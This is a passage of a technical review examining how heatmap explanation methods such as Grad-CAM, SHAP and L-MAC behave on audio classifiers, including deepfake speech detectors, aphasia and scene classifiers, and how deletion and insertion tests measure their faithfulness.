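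Both the amount of silence and the sound within it can help detect a fake, depending on its type. When Zhang and colleagues used only the proportion of silence as the score, the error rate was below 8% for every text-to-speech system in the evaluation set. For three voice conversion systems, which make a real recording sound like someone else, the error rate was 46–47%, close to guessing. Voice conversion keeps the original pauses but often alters the faint sounds in them. Replacing silence with zeros, which preserves its length but removes these sounds, raised SENet's overall error rate from 1.1% to 3.4%.

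Detectors may need separate cues for text-to-speech and voice conversion. *Interpretable Temporal Class Activation Representation for Audio Spoofing Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a detector that produces its own activation map over time and was trained on three classes: bona fide speech, text-to-speech and voice conversion. Its error rate on ASVspoof 2019 was 0.51%, compared with 4.26% when it was trained on only two classes.

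Heatmaps can struggle to show reliance on silence because the evidence for a fake may be silence that is missing. Suppose two detectors classify a ten-frame recording by its proportion of silence:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The filter outputs 1 for | Silent frames | Speech frames |
| Spoofed logit | 1 − 2 × mean | 2 × mean − 1 |
| Logit with four silent frames | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM map for "spoofed" | Blank | All six speech frames |

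The two detectors output identical logits for any given recording, but their heatmaps differ. The first heatmap is blank because the filter's only weight is negative. The second highlights speech, even though the detector measures only the balance between speech and silence. A heatmap that is bright over speech therefore doesn't rule out that a detector relies on pauses.

Zhang and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps for SENet, using one genuine recording and three fakes. For the two text-to-speech fakes, the maps mainly highlighted the silence at the start. For the genuine recording and the voice conversion fake, they mainly highlighted speech below 1,000 Hz. This agrees with the silence experiments, but four recordings are too few to establish a general pattern.

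### Four explanations of one detector

Grinberg and colleagues compared four explanation methods on the same detector and recordings: Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and their own transformer relevance method, GATR. The two SHAP methods take the difference between the detector's output for a recording and its output for a reference input, and divide that difference among the points of the waveform.

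On ASVspoof 2019, Grad-CAM rated speech as more important than non-speech for both genuine and fake recordings, while DeepSHAP rated non-speech higher. GATR rated non-speech as the most important part of genuine recordings but the least important part of fakes. The detector and data were the same throughout, so these conflicts must come from the explanation methods.

The choice of reference may explain some of the differences between the GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP results. GradientSHAP compared each recording with a waveform of zeros. Because it multiplies each point's difference from the reference by a gradient, near-silent points receive almost no importance even if the detector relies on them. DeepSHAP used 20 genuine recordings as its reference, which avoids this built-in preference for loud parts.

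To test faithfulness, Grinberg and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise, starting with either the most or the least highlighted parts, and measured the area under the resulting curve of error rates. A good map should give a large area when the most highlighted parts are replaced first and a small area when the least highlighted parts are. The second dataset, In-the-Wild, contains more realistic recordings.

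| Method | ASVspoof 2019, most highlighted replaced | ASVspoof 2019, least highlighted replaced | In-the-Wild, most highlighted replaced | In-the-Wild, least highlighted replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 7.1 | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 | 6.7 | 42.4 | 18.2 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | 10.6 | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| GATR | 14.6 | 2.2 | 25.8 | 12.7 |

Grad-CAM had the smallest gap between the two scores on both datasets. On ASVspoof 2019, replacing the parts it highlighted most did only slightly more damage than replacing the parts it highlighted least. The Grad-CAM result that speech matters more is therefore weak evidence about this detector.

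GradientSHAP had the largest gap on both datasets, but Grinberg and colleagues preferred GATR because it did best on most of their measures. They also multiplied each recording by its heatmap and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. On the In-the-Wild recordings, this agreement score was 0.94 for GATR, 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.67 for GradientSHAP, though this test is biased towards broad maps.

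GradientSHAP also did worse on PartialSpoof, where it scored the genuine stretches of fake recordings higher than the spoofed ones, while the other three methods scored the spoofed stretches higher. This check assumes that the detector relies on the spoofed stretches, but it might also use the joins or the contrast with the genuine speech. The methods were also close on the proportion of the heatmap that fell within spoofed stretches, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.45.

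### Data, detectors and methods

The dataset has a large effect on how much a detector depends on silence. Tamiazzo and colleagues trained the same small network on three datasets, then retrained it after removing either the quiet frames or the louder ones. The network's input is linear prediction coefficients, which describe how well each sound sample can be predicted from the 30 before it. They calculated the coefficients before removing any frames, so the cuts didn't distort them.

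| Dataset | All frames | Quiet frames removed | Louder frames removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.0% | 29.9% | 6.4% |
| Fake-or-Real | 0.6% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| DiffSSD | 3.0% | 5.5% | 6.8% |

On ASVspoof 2019, removing the louder frames hardly changed the error rate, but removing the quiet ones increased it fivefold. On DiffSSD, whose fakes come from newer diffusion-based systems, removing the louder frames raised the error rate slightly more than removing the quiet ones. The conclusion that silence matters more can therefore reverse when only the dataset changes.

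The sample heatmaps for this network often highlighted quiet frames and transitions, which agrees with the ASVspoof 2019 and Fake-or-Real results. But the network ends in global max pooling, where Grad-CAM can highlight cells that contributed nothing to the score, so the removal tests are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

Grinberg and colleagues also found differences between datasets when they applied GATR to a single detector. Low-energy speech was the most important part of the fakes from ASVspoof 2019 but the least important part of those from In-the-Wild. Unstressed vowels ranked highest among speech sounds on ASVspoof 2019, but all types of vowel were about equally important on In-the-Wild. Taylor and colleagues' phoneme patterns come from a single dataset, ASVspoof 5, so they may not carry over to others either.

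The type of detector probably matters less. Tamiazzo and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Grinberg and colleagues' because the latter's detector takes a raw waveform, while linear prediction coefficients are sensitive to the faint echoes in pauses. But waveform detectors such as AASIST and RawNet2 can depend on silence too. Adding genuine silence to fakes raised AASIST's error rate from 1.6% to 15.9%, and Müller and colleagues found that training RawNet2 without the opening and closing silences raised its error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%. The size of the effect does vary by detector, as the added silence raised the error rate by 22 percentage points for SENet and 14 for AASIST.

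Grinberg and colleagues' comparison shows that changing the explanation method can reverse the result for the same detector and data. The choice of logit to explain can also reverse it. For the detector that Liu and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 2019, the RCQ of bona fide non-speech was −33.4% when they explained the spoofed logit and 38.7% when they explained the bona fide logit. Depending on the logit they choose, researchers who draw only one map could conclude that the detector largely ignores pauses or that it relies on them.

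The dataset is therefore the best-supported explanation for real differences in how much detectors rely on silence. The choice of method or logit can also make heatmaps disagree for the same detector. It is still unclear whether Grinberg and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 detector relies on silence, because they replaced highlighted parts with noise but didn't specifically remove or add silence. Attaching silence from genuine recordings to fakes, as Zhang and colleagues did, would test this directly.

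## What heatmaps show in other speech and sound classifiers

Researchers know exactly where the fake words are in partly fake speech, but for most other sounds, nobody has marked the parts that a classifier should use. For these sounds, researchers therefore compare the heatmaps with phonetic knowledge, medical scores, their own expectations or a second explanation method. Many of these comparisons use only two or three pictures.

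### Known cues for vowels

Phoneticians know which frequencies distinguish one vowel from another, mainly those of the formants. In *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning*, James, Balamurali and colleagues (2024) used this knowledge to check ResNet-101, an image network they had retrained to recognise five American English vowels. Their data were 79,269 clips of a single speaker.

One copy of the network received frequencies up to 11,025 Hz and was more than 96% accurate. Another received only frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, which include the first four formants of all five vowels. The table shows where the plain CAM map for each vowel was brightest.

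| Vowel | First formant | Brightest, full range | Brightest, up to 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| /i/ (s**ee**) | 385 Hz | Above 5,500 Hz | New area at 500–1,000 Hz |
| /u/ (t**oo**) | 400 Hz | Above 5,500 Hz | New area at 500–1,000 Hz |
| /æ/ (c**a**t) | 800 Hz | 500–1,000 Hz and above 3,500 Hz | Much the same |
| /ɝ/ (b**ir**d) | 590 Hz | 500–1,000 Hz | 1,500–2,500 Hz |
| /ɑ/ (f**a**ther) | 710 Hz | 1,000–3,500 Hz | Below 1,000 Hz |

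James and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly focus on formants, as linguists do. The full-range maps only partly support this, because for /i/ and /u/ they were brightest well above the formants. This may reflect the shape of these vowels' spectra or, as the researchers suggest, noise in the recordings. Removing everything above 4,000 Hz barely changed which vowels the network confused, so a network can learn these vowels without the high frequencies, but the network trained on the full range may still have relied on them.

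The maps are also too coarse to isolate a single formant. ResNet-101 reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the frequency axis is linear, each cell in the full-range map covers 1,575 Hz, so the bottom row contains the first formants of all five vowels. A bright area near 800 Hz is therefore weak evidence that the network used the first formant of /æ/ rather than something else in that row.

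A third copy separated vowels from voiceless consonants such as "s" and "t" with more than 98% accuracy. For the consonants, the map was brightest below 700 Hz, where a vowel would have its pitch but a voiceless consonant has little energy. So a heatmap can highlight the absence of sound if some filter responds to quiet there.

The statements about frequencies are based on only one displayed map per class, although the accuracy figures come from thousands of clips. The maps also don't explain some errors, such as the confusion of /i/ with /ɝ/.

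### Clinical labels for aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage, usually from a stroke. Clinicians summarise its severity with the Aphasia Quotient, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores indicating more severe aphasia. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to separate Cantonese speakers with aphasia who scored at least 90 from those who scored lower. The network rates three-second spectrograms and averages the ratings for each speaker.

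The network has a single output, so Qin and colleagues used the ordinary Grad-CAM map to show evidence for mild aphasia and the negated map to show evidence for more severe aphasia. Pauses counted towards severe aphasia and speech towards mild. The evidence for mild aphasia was strongest at boundaries between speech and silence and where formant frequencies were changing. Some of these patterns resemble features the researchers had previously designed by hand, such as average pause length and syllables per second.

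This description is based on pictures of two 15-second stretches, one from each of two speakers whom the network classified correctly. One of the network's mistakes also fits the description. It placed a man with a score of 66.8 in the mild group when he spoke fluently but used few words related to the topic, as would be expected if it responds to fluency and ignores meaning.

Qin and colleagues also suggest that formant movement may explain why the network did better than their earlier system, which lacked this feature. However, the network classified 82.4% of the 91 speakers correctly and the earlier system 81.3%, a difference of one person, so there is little improvement to explain.

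The Aphasia Quotient describes a whole speaker, so it can't show whether a heatmap marks the right moment. *AQFormer* (Usha and Alex, 2026) attempted a comparison in time. Its classifier identifies which of 15 words, such as "cactus" or "volcano", a person with aphasia was trying to say. It uses WavLM features and the speaker's Aphasia Quotient, and it identified the word correctly in 114 of 118 recordings from people who were not in the training data.

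Usha and Alex also built an "aphasia filter", a set of rules that marks pauses, mispronounced phonemes and gaps at word boundaries. The rules use software that detects speech and aligns it with the expected phonemes. They multiply a CAM from the transformer by this filter to get what they call the impairment-focused map.

The abstract reports an overlap (IoU) of 0.461 with phoneme boundaries, but this figure is for the filter alone on mispronounced words and involves no heatmap. It also reports an overlap of 0.712 between the impairment-focused map and detected error regions, although the body of the paper gives 0.807 in one analysis and 0.721 in another. In both cases the reference regions come from alignment software, not human annotation. Usha and Alex acknowledge that such software is less reliable for severe aphasia.

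These are measurements over hundreds of recordings, but the test is partly circular. The filter uses phoneme alignment to find errors, the reference regions come from phoneme alignment too, and the filter then decides which parts of the map remain. A comparison with simpler ways of marking the errors makes the filter's role clear:

| What marks the errors | Overlap with error regions |
|---|---|
| CAM map without the filter | 0.150 |
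| Loudness | 0.300 |
| Quietness | 0.324 |
| Filter values in shuffled order | 0.405 |
| Filter alone | 0.472 |
| CAM map with the filter | 0.721 |

Without the filter, the map did worse than shuffled values. Elsewhere the paper gives an unfiltered overlap of 0.470 for mispronounced words, without explaining the difference. The filter changes the heatmap but not the classifier, though Usha and Alex conclude that it steers attention towards impaired speech.

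A faithful heatmap may overlap little with the mispronounced parts of a word. The classifier has to identify the intended word, and the well-pronounced parts of "volcano" are probably better evidence for that. The filtered heatmap could still help a therapist find mispronunciations, but the filter finds many of them without the heatmap.

### Events and background in acoustic scenes

An acoustic scene classifier names the place where someone made a recording, such as a park or a metro station. In *Enhancing Sound Texture in CNN-Based Acoustic Scene Classification*, Wu and Lee (2019) found that bright, distinct sounds generally drew little Grad-CAM activation, while the steady background drew more. In a recording from a residential area, for example, the map was weak during the first three seconds, when birds sang. The networks seemed to work differently from a person, who might identify a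 place by events such as birdsong or a train's brakes.

Wu and Lee call this background the sound texture. They showed maps from two networks for three recordings, made in a metro station, a residential area and a train. They caution that the events might be unimportant for the task or that the networks might have failed to learn them.

The maps led them to change the networks' input so that texture would stand out more. They tried three kinds of image processing on the mel spectrograms:

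- **Difference of Gaussians** blurs the picture twice, once slightly more than the other, and subtracts one result from the other. Uniform areas cancel and edges remain.
- **The Sobel operator** replaces each point with the steepness of the change in brightness around it.
- **Median filtering** takes the median of a window about half a second long and seven frequency bands high, then subtracts it from the point at the centre. This removes slow drift in the background.

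Wu and Lee retrained both networks on each kind of input. Accuracy rose in every case, measured on the evaluation set of a public challenge and averaged over three runs:

| Input | Network with fully connected layers | Network with global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original spectrogram | 65.8% | 68.1% |
| Sobel operator | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Difference of Gaussians | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Median filtering | 75.7% | 75.4% |

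The gain is real, but it doesn't confirm the reading of the heatmaps. Edge detection also sharpens the outlines of birdsong, and subtracting a half-second median preserves short events while removing steady sound. The best of the three methods came from earlier work on scene classification, so finding it didn't require heatmaps. Removing either the events or the background between them from the recordings would test the claim about texture more directly.

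Hu, Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with CAM in *A Two-Stage Approach to Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020). In a metro station recording, the map was brightest during the first five seconds, which contained brakes and a horn. In a bus recording, it was bright during a braking noise and weak during the speech that followed. They suggest that speech occurs in too many places to identify a bus.

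They attribute the disagreement to the length of the input. Wu and Lee cut their recordings into one-second pieces, while Hu and colleagues used all ten seconds, which gives a network a better chance of capturing an event that lasts several seconds. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their networks, training data and scene classes. Hu and colleagues showed two recordings and Wu and Lee three, so the disagreement could also come from the choice of examples. Training one network on both lengths and averaging the maps over many labelled events would help settle the question.

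The bus example suggests that each account could be right for different sounds. Braking noise is common in buses and rare in parks, whereas birds sing in many outdoor places. A network might therefore use sounds like braking and ignore sounds like birdsong.

People can also accept a heatmap too readily when it matches their expectations. Elsayed (2026), in *Explainable Lightweight Compact Deep Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, applied Grad-CAM to one utterance that a small network had labelled "surprise". The map was brightest at low to middle frequencies while the person was speaking. Elsayed takes this as a sign that the model uses "meaningful emotional cues rather than spurious patterns". But speech has most of its energy at those frequencies whatever the emotion, so a map that only followed the voice would look similar. Comparing the maps for "surprise" and "anger" on the same utterance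 would be a first check of whether the heatmap depends on the emotion.

### Four explanations of birdsong

When researchers have no reference for the right answer, they can compare one explanation method with another. Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, did this for the songs of Bewick's wren, a small North American bird. Their network distinguishes the Eastern song type from the Mexican one and was right for 94.8% of 806 test clips. They picked one clip of each type at random and explained both with four methods:

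- **LIME** divides the spectrogram into patches, here 100, and switches random combinations of them on and off. It then fits a simple model to the results. The highlighted patches changed from run to run and sometimes contained no sound.
- **SHAP** outlined some relevant parts of the songs. Because the computation was slow, Faruqui and colleagues calculated a single mask from 50 background samples and applied it to every picture, so it couldn't adapt to the clip.
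- **Grad-CAM** highlighted repeated notes near the end of both songs. For the Mexican song, it also highlighted the reverberation after the bird had stopped.
- **DeepLIFT** compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, here a plain white picture. It highlighted similar notes but not the reverberation.

Faruqui and colleagues judged DeepLIFT's maps the easiest for birdsong experts to interpret. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM both highlighted the closing trills, which people also often notice first when they compare the two song types. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on visual inspection of a few clips.

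DeepLIFT's map may be cleaner partly because of its reference. A point that matches the reference contributes nothing, so with a white reference, the empty white areas of the spectrogram must stay dark in the heatmap. Faint echoes differ little from white, so they may contribute little too. A black reference might change the result.

The bright reverberation in the Grad-CAM map also has several possible causes. The network's layer sizes give each cell in its last convolutional layer a receptive field of about 325 milliseconds, so a cell centred up to 160 milliseconds after the song can still respond to its final notes. The network might also use the echo to tell the two song types apart, if they came from places with different acoustics. Cutting off the echo and classifying the clip again would separate these explanations. If the network did use the echo, a map that omits it would be less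 faithful, even if it looks cleaner to an expert.

Faruqui and colleagues combined the Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps by taking either the average or the maximum of the two at each point. They report that the maximum highlighted the largest share of pixels and treat this as a sign that it captures more relevant features. But the maximum can never be lower than either map or their average, so this result was certain in advance.

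They also found clusters of similar songs within each type, and the maps differed between clusters. The main comparison used only one example per class, which can't represent the whole class.

### A quality score instead of a class

As with Heritage and colleagues' model of synthetic speech, Grad-CAM can explain a rating instead of a class. Schmidt, Delgado and Brendel (2026), in *A Robust, Explainable, and Efficient Deep Metric for Speech and General Audio Quality*, predict how good a recording sounds after compression, with 5 as the score of a clean recording. They apply Grad-CAM to the distance from that score:

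L = |5 − predicted score|

For any prediction below 5, raising L means lowering the score, so the heatmap marks what made the recording sound worse, much like the counterfactual map for a class.

The network's input is 11 measures from an older quality standard, such as the loudness of added noise or the bandwidth of the signal. Each measure has values for 109 frequency bands over time. Schmidt and colleagues draw the heatmap at the first convolutional layer because each measure already has a meaning. The heatmap can then show the kind of fault as well as its position, which a heatmap over an ordinary spectrogram can't do.

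The heatmaps cover four damaged recordings. When a filter had removed the high frequencies, the two bandwidth measures were brightest, as expected. For noise, the measure of noise loudness was prominent. For a mismatch in tonality, however, the measure designed to detect harmonic structure in the error was almost dark. Two general loudness measures were bright in nearly every case.

Schmidt and colleagues also made two test items, each three seconds long, with distortion in a known place. One had distortion only between the 1- and 2-second marks, and the other only between 1.1 and 7.5 kHz. In both cases the heatmap was concentrated in the distorted region.

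Choosing the location in advance makes this a better test than interpreting a map afterwards, though two items are very few. The test is also easy for this network, because several of its inputs measure the difference between the damaged recording and the original and are close to zero wherever the two match. A map of the inputs alone would probably show the damage too. A harder test would include two faults of different severity and check whether the map gives the more severe one higher values.

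### Turning a heatmap into sound

A listener may find it easier to recognise a highlighted sound than to read a bright patch on a spectrogram. Software can make the heatmap audible by using it as a filter:

1. Compute a spectrogram of the recording with a short-time Fourier transform. This gives a magnitude |X| and a phase φ (the position within the wave's cycle) for each frequency and time.
2. Stretch the heatmap to the size of this spectrogram. If the classifier uses mel bands, each frequency takes the value of the band that contains it.
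3. Multiply the magnitudes by the heatmap M, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the result with the original phase and invert the transform:

sound = ISTFT( M ∘ |X| × e^(iφ) )

Starting from the ordinary spectrogram avoids a problem with mel spectrograms, which merge neighbouring frequencies and therefore can't be inverted exactly.

When a heatmap is used to filter audio, parts that look faint in the picture can remain clearly audible because hearing is roughly logarithmic. A heatmap value of 0.5 lowers a sound by only 6 decibels, and 0.1 lowers it by 20. Setting values below a threshold to zero silences the faint parts, but what the listener hears then depends on the threshold chosen. The filter also can't separate overlapping sounds, so everything in a bright region comes through.

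Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to acoustic scenes. They turned Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps into frequency-selective filters for a ResNet-based classifier and published five recordings, each with both filtered versions. They report that people can interpret the results and that the method could help examine and improve such models. The five examples demonstrate the technique but don't measure how well the filtered sounds explain the classifier's decisions.

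### Training a network to produce the mask

Grad-CAM's maps are often too coarse to work well as filters. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, instead train a second network, a decoder, to produce the mask. Their method, L-MAC, leaves the classifier unchanged and feeds its four deepest internal representations to the decoder. Training minimises

λ_in × CE(f(M ∘ X), y) − λ_out × CE(f((1 − M) ∘ X), y) + R(M)

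Here f is the classifier, y is the class it predicted for the full recording, and λ_in and λ_out set the balance between the terms. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives y a high probability. The classifier should therefore still recognise y in the sound that the mask keeps, but not in the sound that it removes. Keeping the whole recording would satisfy both aims, so R penalises large masks.

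Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a classifier of 50 everyday sounds, measuring its performance over whole test sets. One set contained sounds with background noise, like the training data, and another contained mixtures of two sounds. The average increase is the share of recordings for which masking made the classifier more confident. The fall in class score is how much removing the highlighted part lowers the score.

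| Measure | Test sounds | Grad-CAM | L-MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase | With noise | 8.5% | 36.3% |
| Average increase | Mixtures | 14.1% | 60.6% |
| Fall in class score | With noise | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Fall in class score | Mixtures | 0.25 | 0.39 |

L-MAC did better than Grad-CAM on every row, but its decoder is trained to do almost exactly what these tests measure, while Grad-CAM uses a formula without that training. The gap was small when the test removed the highlighted part of noisy sounds, instead of keeping it, and measured how far the class score fell.

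The size of the masks is stronger evidence for L-MAC. When speech was playing in the background, its masks had an average value of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for Grad-CAM. Removing what L-MAC highlighted still lowered the class score by 0.33, almost as much as removing the entire recording (0.35). Removing what Grad-CAM's larger masks highlighted lowered it by 0.28.

Even so, a listener can't assume that the classifier would give the filtered sound the same label as the original. On the noisy sounds, the labels matched in only 42% of cases for L-MAC, 33% for Grad-CAM and 6% for guided backpropagation, one of the two methods that Bicer and colleagues made audible.

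In a listening test, fifteen people heard nine mixtures and rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the sound that belonged to the predicted class, while also considering audio quality. The test used Listen-to-Interpret, an earlier method for producing audible explanations, as the comparison and did not include Grad-CAM.

| Method | Four examples from the earlier method's website | Five new mixtures |
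|---|---|---|
| Listen-to-Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, best-rated fine-tuned version | 63.7 | 67.2 |

The fine-tuned version learns to keep more of the original sound when its mask already resembles the recording. Listeners preferred it, but its average increase on mixtures was 45.9%, compared with 60.6% without fine-tuning. The listeners judged whether they could hear the named sound, and a method can get better ratings on that while becoming less faithful to the classifier.

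Paissan and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. L-MAC's masks soon lost their original focus, but the Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. Grad-CAM had passed the earlier tests on image networks, but this result suggests that its maps for this sound classifier depended more on the recording than on what the network had learned.

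## Testing whether the highlighted parts matter to the model

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the sound under its brightest parts should lower the class score more than removing the same amount of sound from elsewhere. Deletion and insertion tests check this by changing the input and running the model again. Other tests keep the recording the same and change the model to see whether the heatmap changes.

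### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out both tests for photographs. On a spectrogram, the deletion test works like this:

1. Rank all the points of the spectrogram by their heatmap value.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill value, such as zero.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the class. With many recordings, accuracy can take its place.
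4. Repeat with the next few per cent until nothing is left.
5. Plot the results against the share removed and compute the area under the curve.

The deletion test removes points from the input, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest. A good map gives a small area under the curve of the model's score, because the score falls early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the points in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

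For example, the cells of the earlier four-cell network contribute −0.375, 0.375, 1 and 0 to a logit of 1, and the heatmap is (0, 0.375, 1, 0). For simplicity, in the table we remove cells of the feature maps instead of sound. Cells 1 and 4 tie at zero in the heatmap, so we remove cell 1 before cell 4 by choice.

| Logit after removing or restoring | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
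| Deletion, heatmap order | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Deletion, random order (average) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insertion, heatmap order | 0 | 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Insertion, random order (average) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The random order is the baseline. Its average area is the same in both tests if they use the same fill, because removing a random 30% of the points leaves the same kind of input as restoring a random 70%. The comparison with this baseline is needed because a small deletion area may only mean that the model is fragile.

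Results from different datasets aren't comparable either. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) started with a flat line and restored the points of the original time series, most important first, until the model gave its original label in 90% of cases. On data where a single odd reading could decide the label, restoring 1% of the points was enough with all 12 explanation methods. On FordA, a manufacturing dataset, it took between 33% and 90%, depending on the method.

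On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Their own method, RISE, scored 0.108 and 0.727. RISE makes its maps by masking the picture thousands of times and recording the class score each time, so a masking test suits it, as it suits Score-CAM. The comparison doesn't include a random order as a baseline, so it is hard to say how far either method is above chance.

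The deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. On time series, *TimeREISE* (2022) found opposite results for the two tests, with noisy, spiky maps doing better on insertion. On photographs, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that insertion favoured spread-out maps and deletion favoured sharp ones. The shape of a map therefore affects its score, regardless of how accurately the map reflects the model.

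### Masked sound is unlike training sound

The main objection to these tests is that the network was trained on whole recordings, not on spectrograms with holes in them, so a fall in the score may be due to the missing evidence or to the unfamiliar holes. A mask can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch on a blank canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. On a spectrogram, the edge of a hole looks like a sound that starts or stops abruptly, and a detector that relies on joins might well respond to it.

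One response is to use a less abrupt fill. *RISE* starts its insertion test from a blurred picture, which has fewer sharp edges, and this raised the scores of all the methods. For deletion, it uses a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. Löffler and colleagues fill gaps in time series with the dataset's mean at that time step, to stay closer to real data. But no fill is neutral. In the toy network at the start, replacing the same peak with zero raised the logit, and replacing it with 1 lowered it. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds for several fills.

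Filling with noise, as Grinberg and colleagues did for speech, avoids the dead silence that zeros can produce. But noise would be a poor fill for a classifier that has "rain" among its classes, because it can sound like rain.

*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real input, so its early steps stay close to the kind of data the model was trained on. By the same reasoning, the first few per cent of a deletion curve should be more reliable than the rest.

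Retraining also addresses the problem of unfamiliar holes, but it takes more computation. The remove-and-retrain test cuts the top-ranked points out of the recordings, trains a new network on what remains, so that it learns from recordings with holes, and measures its accuracy. Paissan and colleagues ran this test with the masks from L-MAC, their trained alternative to Grad-CAM. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell faster than when they removed random points.

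But the retrained network is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If it does, its accuracy stays high even though the map correctly showed what the original used. The holes can also reveal the class. If removing the highlighted region for "siren" always leaves a hole shaped like a rising stripe, the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Retraining therefore tests whether the highlighted sound carries information about the class, not whether the original model used it.

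Choosing a better baseline mask may improve the test more than choosing a better fill for the removed parts. Random masking removes scattered points across the whole spectrogram, while a Grad-CAM mask removes a few large blobs, so the two distort the input in different ways. Shifting the heatmap along the time axis, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, gives a baseline mask with the same shape in a different place. If the shifted mask reduces the model's performance as much as the original, the drop is probably caused by the holes themselves.

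### Picking one speaker out of a joined recording

*Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* used deletion and insertion to compare Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Layer-CAM on a network that tells 5,994 speakers apart. (The experiments used Grad-CAM++, although it appears as "Grad-CAM" in the abstract and conclusion.) The researchers started with 2,000 single-speaker recordings from the training data and removed the pauses, because all three methods could already separate speech from silence.

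The tests compared the three methods with two baselines, a random order and a plain left-to-right order. All three were far above the random order in the insertion test and far below the left-to-right order in the deletion test. They did less well against the other baseline in each test. Revealing whole frames from left to right also raised accuracy quickly, and punching random holes also lowered it quickly, which the researchers attributed to random noise being very harmful. This is an example of the problem of unfamiliar input, because scattered holes hurt the network even when they are not chosen for their importance. The deletion result is therefore weaker evidence than the insertion result.

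Another experiment joined recordings of a target speaker, A, with recordings of other speakers, B and C. The software computed a heatmap for A, multiplied the spectrogram by it and ran the network again on the result, with "A" as the correct answer. The table shows accuracy for four arrangements, each with 2,000 recordings.

| Map used as a mask | A–B | A–B–A | B–A–B | A–B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
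| None | 49.15% | 83.55% | 15.35% | 30.30% |
| Grad-CAM++, last block | 49.20% | 82.10% | 17.20% | 30.10% |
| Score-CAM, last block | 48.25% | 82.65% | 16.15% | 29.20% |
| Layer-CAM, last block | 53.20% | 82.90% | 24.05% | 34.65% |
| Layer-CAM, second block | 61.85% | 85.00% | 35.20% | 45.15% |
| Layer-CAM, first block | 6.75% | 8.90% | 4.15% | 3.90% |
| Layer-CAM, all four blocks | 71.55% | 92.20% | 44.60% | 58.90% |

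When speaker A's speech was placed between two stretches of speaker B's, multiplying the recording by the Layer-CAM map averaged over all blocks nearly tripled the accuracy. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM maps made little difference to accuracy. In the single-speaker examples, these maps tended to cover all the speech, and multiplying a recording by such a map changes the recording little.

The paper's summary of these numbers overstates Layer-CAM's advantage. It says that the maps from all layers improve accuracy, but the first-block map cut accuracy drastically in every arrangement, to 4.15% for B–A–B. For A–B–A, the maps from the third and last blocks also did slightly worse than no mask. The paper also says that the other two methods never beat the unmasked recording, but Grad-CAM++ did for B–A–B, by only 37 recordings out of 2,000, compared with 585 for Layer-CAM over all blocks.

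Oddly, the first-block map helps when averaged with the other three. Without it, their average reaches only 28.65% for B–A–B. The first-block map may be so thin that it erases most of the voice when used alone but only sharpens the contrast when averaged.

The researchers conclude that Layer-CAM is the only reliable method of the three. One reason for caution is that the software must be given the correct speaker before it can draw the map. A mask built from the points that raise speaker A's score may push the network towards "A" even where B is speaking. This could be tested by drawing the map for someone who isn't in the recording. If the network then often identified that person, the evidence would be coming from the mask and not from the speech. In one recording shown in the paper, the Layer-CAM map excluded the other speaker almost perfectly, so at least some of the gain probably comes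 from finding the right stretch.

### A deletion test that stops early

Xu and colleagues object to masking the whole input because most values in a typical heatmap are close to zero. The order of those values is nearly arbitrary, so the later part of the curve measures something like random masking. In the four-cell example, cells 1 and 4 are tied, and removing cell 4 before cell 1 changes the deletion area from 0.03 to −0.06.

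Their version of the test masks only points with a normalised value above 0.2, and at most half of the spectrogram. It also drops insertion, because the three insertion curves in the earlier speaker study nearly overlapped. That is a weak reason, since the methods may have been about equally good.

The printed pseudocode appears to invert the mask. It sets the highlighted points to 1 and multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, which would keep those points and erase the rest. The error is probably only in the printed version, because the text describes removing the highlighted points, and accuracy falls as the masked share grows, as it should if the software removed them.

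The score adds up the drops in accuracy and gives more weight to early ones:

score = Σ_j (P_j − P_(j+1)) / R_j

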